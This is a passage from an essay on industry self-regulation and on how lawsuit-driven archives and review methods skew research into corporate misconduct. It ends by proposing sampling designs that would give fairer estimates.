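Loke concluded that self-regulation is more likely when the danger seems real, the government looks ready to step in and the field is small. Support from respected scientists also helps, as does support from those who can exclude others, such as journals or large customers. In the synthetic DNA market, for example, four companies controlled 80 per cent of sales, and big drug companies pressed manufacturers to screen their orders and customers.

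Governments usually wrote official rules afterwards, but these were not always stricter. The US health department's document on synthetic DNA was weaker than either of the industry's own standards. Loke spent only an hour or two on each lead, and calls the work unpolished and the ratings subjective. The list of factors is best treated as a set of hypotheses, because there are so few cases and several are from biology.

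### Which cases leave records

Loke dropped a seventh promising case, the creation of the Air Commerce Act, for lack of information. The aviation industry had asked for that law, and it seems to have worked well. Cases like this are easy to leave out because few people investigate an arrangement that caused no scandal.

Lawsuits, by contrast, expose company documents that researchers can study. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Recommended Links* include Toxic Docs, a collection of millions of pages of once-secret company papers on asbestos, polyvinyl chloride, benzene, silica and lead. Three of the five industries that White and Bero compared worked with these substances, and a fourth, tobacco, has an even better-known archive. Bero acknowledges that industry examples may dominate this kind of research partly because lawsuits have exposed them, and that most industries' files remain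 closed.

To take another invented example, suppose that 10 companies out of 100 have hidden a danger. Lawsuits open the files of six of them, and of three companies that hid nothing. A historian who reads all nine archives will find that two-thirds of those companies hid a danger, although only a tenth of all 100 did.

Disasters also create records, because governments set up commissions to investigate blowouts and meltdowns but not to study years without accidents. If a company finds a hazard during development and quietly abandons the product, nobody is hurt or sues, so its files stay private. Companies do advertise their successes, but outsiders can rarely check these claims.

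Legg and colleagues' method added to the imbalance. They searched for reviews that mentioned influence, tactics or strategies, and accepted only publications about how industry tries to influence science. Experts on the subject recommended 27 of the 68 publications, more than came from any other source. Legg and colleagues then looked for further publications to fill gaps in their list. This approach makes sense for researchers who want a complete list of industry's methods, but it leaves out companies that funded research and accepted the results, so the review cannot show how common misconduct is.

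The same problem affects comparisons between sectors. Researchers may have found all 19 strategies in the tobacco industry because it behaved worse than other industries, or because they could read its files. Legg and colleagues say that a gap in their table does not show that a sector is innocent, and that lawsuits have revealed less about gambling and mining.

Selection can therefore hide misconduct as well as exaggerate it. A company that successfully conceals a danger leaves no more public evidence than one that had nothing to conceal. Even the sugar papers came to light largely by chance, when a Google search led Kearns to them in the files of a retired chemist who had advised the foundation.

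The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Disinformation Playbook* attributes these deceptive practices to "a small minority of companies", though in many industries. This is notable because the group campaigns against such practices. But a small minority can do great harm if it includes an industry's largest companies, as it did in tobacco.

### What a fair sample would need

To find out how often self-regulation and company-funded research go wrong, researchers would have to choose their cases before knowing the outcomes. They could list every industry safety code in force in one country in a given year, or every chemical that went on sale in a given decade, and pick some at random. They would then have to study the uneventful cases as thoroughly as the scandals.

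Researchers comparing industries would also need records that are available without a lawsuit, including companies' unpublished studies. They would need a comparison for each case, such as independent research on the same question or similar companies outside the scheme. Reviewers should judge each study's quality without knowing who paid for it, because they might otherwise see a re-analysis as manipulation when a company pays for it and as diligence when a university does.

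Turner's team studied the FDA's files on antidepressant trials, and King and Lenox studied the register of toxic emissions. Both found problems, but milder ones than one would expect from the tobacco archive.

Both studies were possible only because a law already required companies to hand over the same information whether or not it was flattering. Few industries have to register their safety studies before starting them. If more did, researchers could sample the registered studies and count how many were published.
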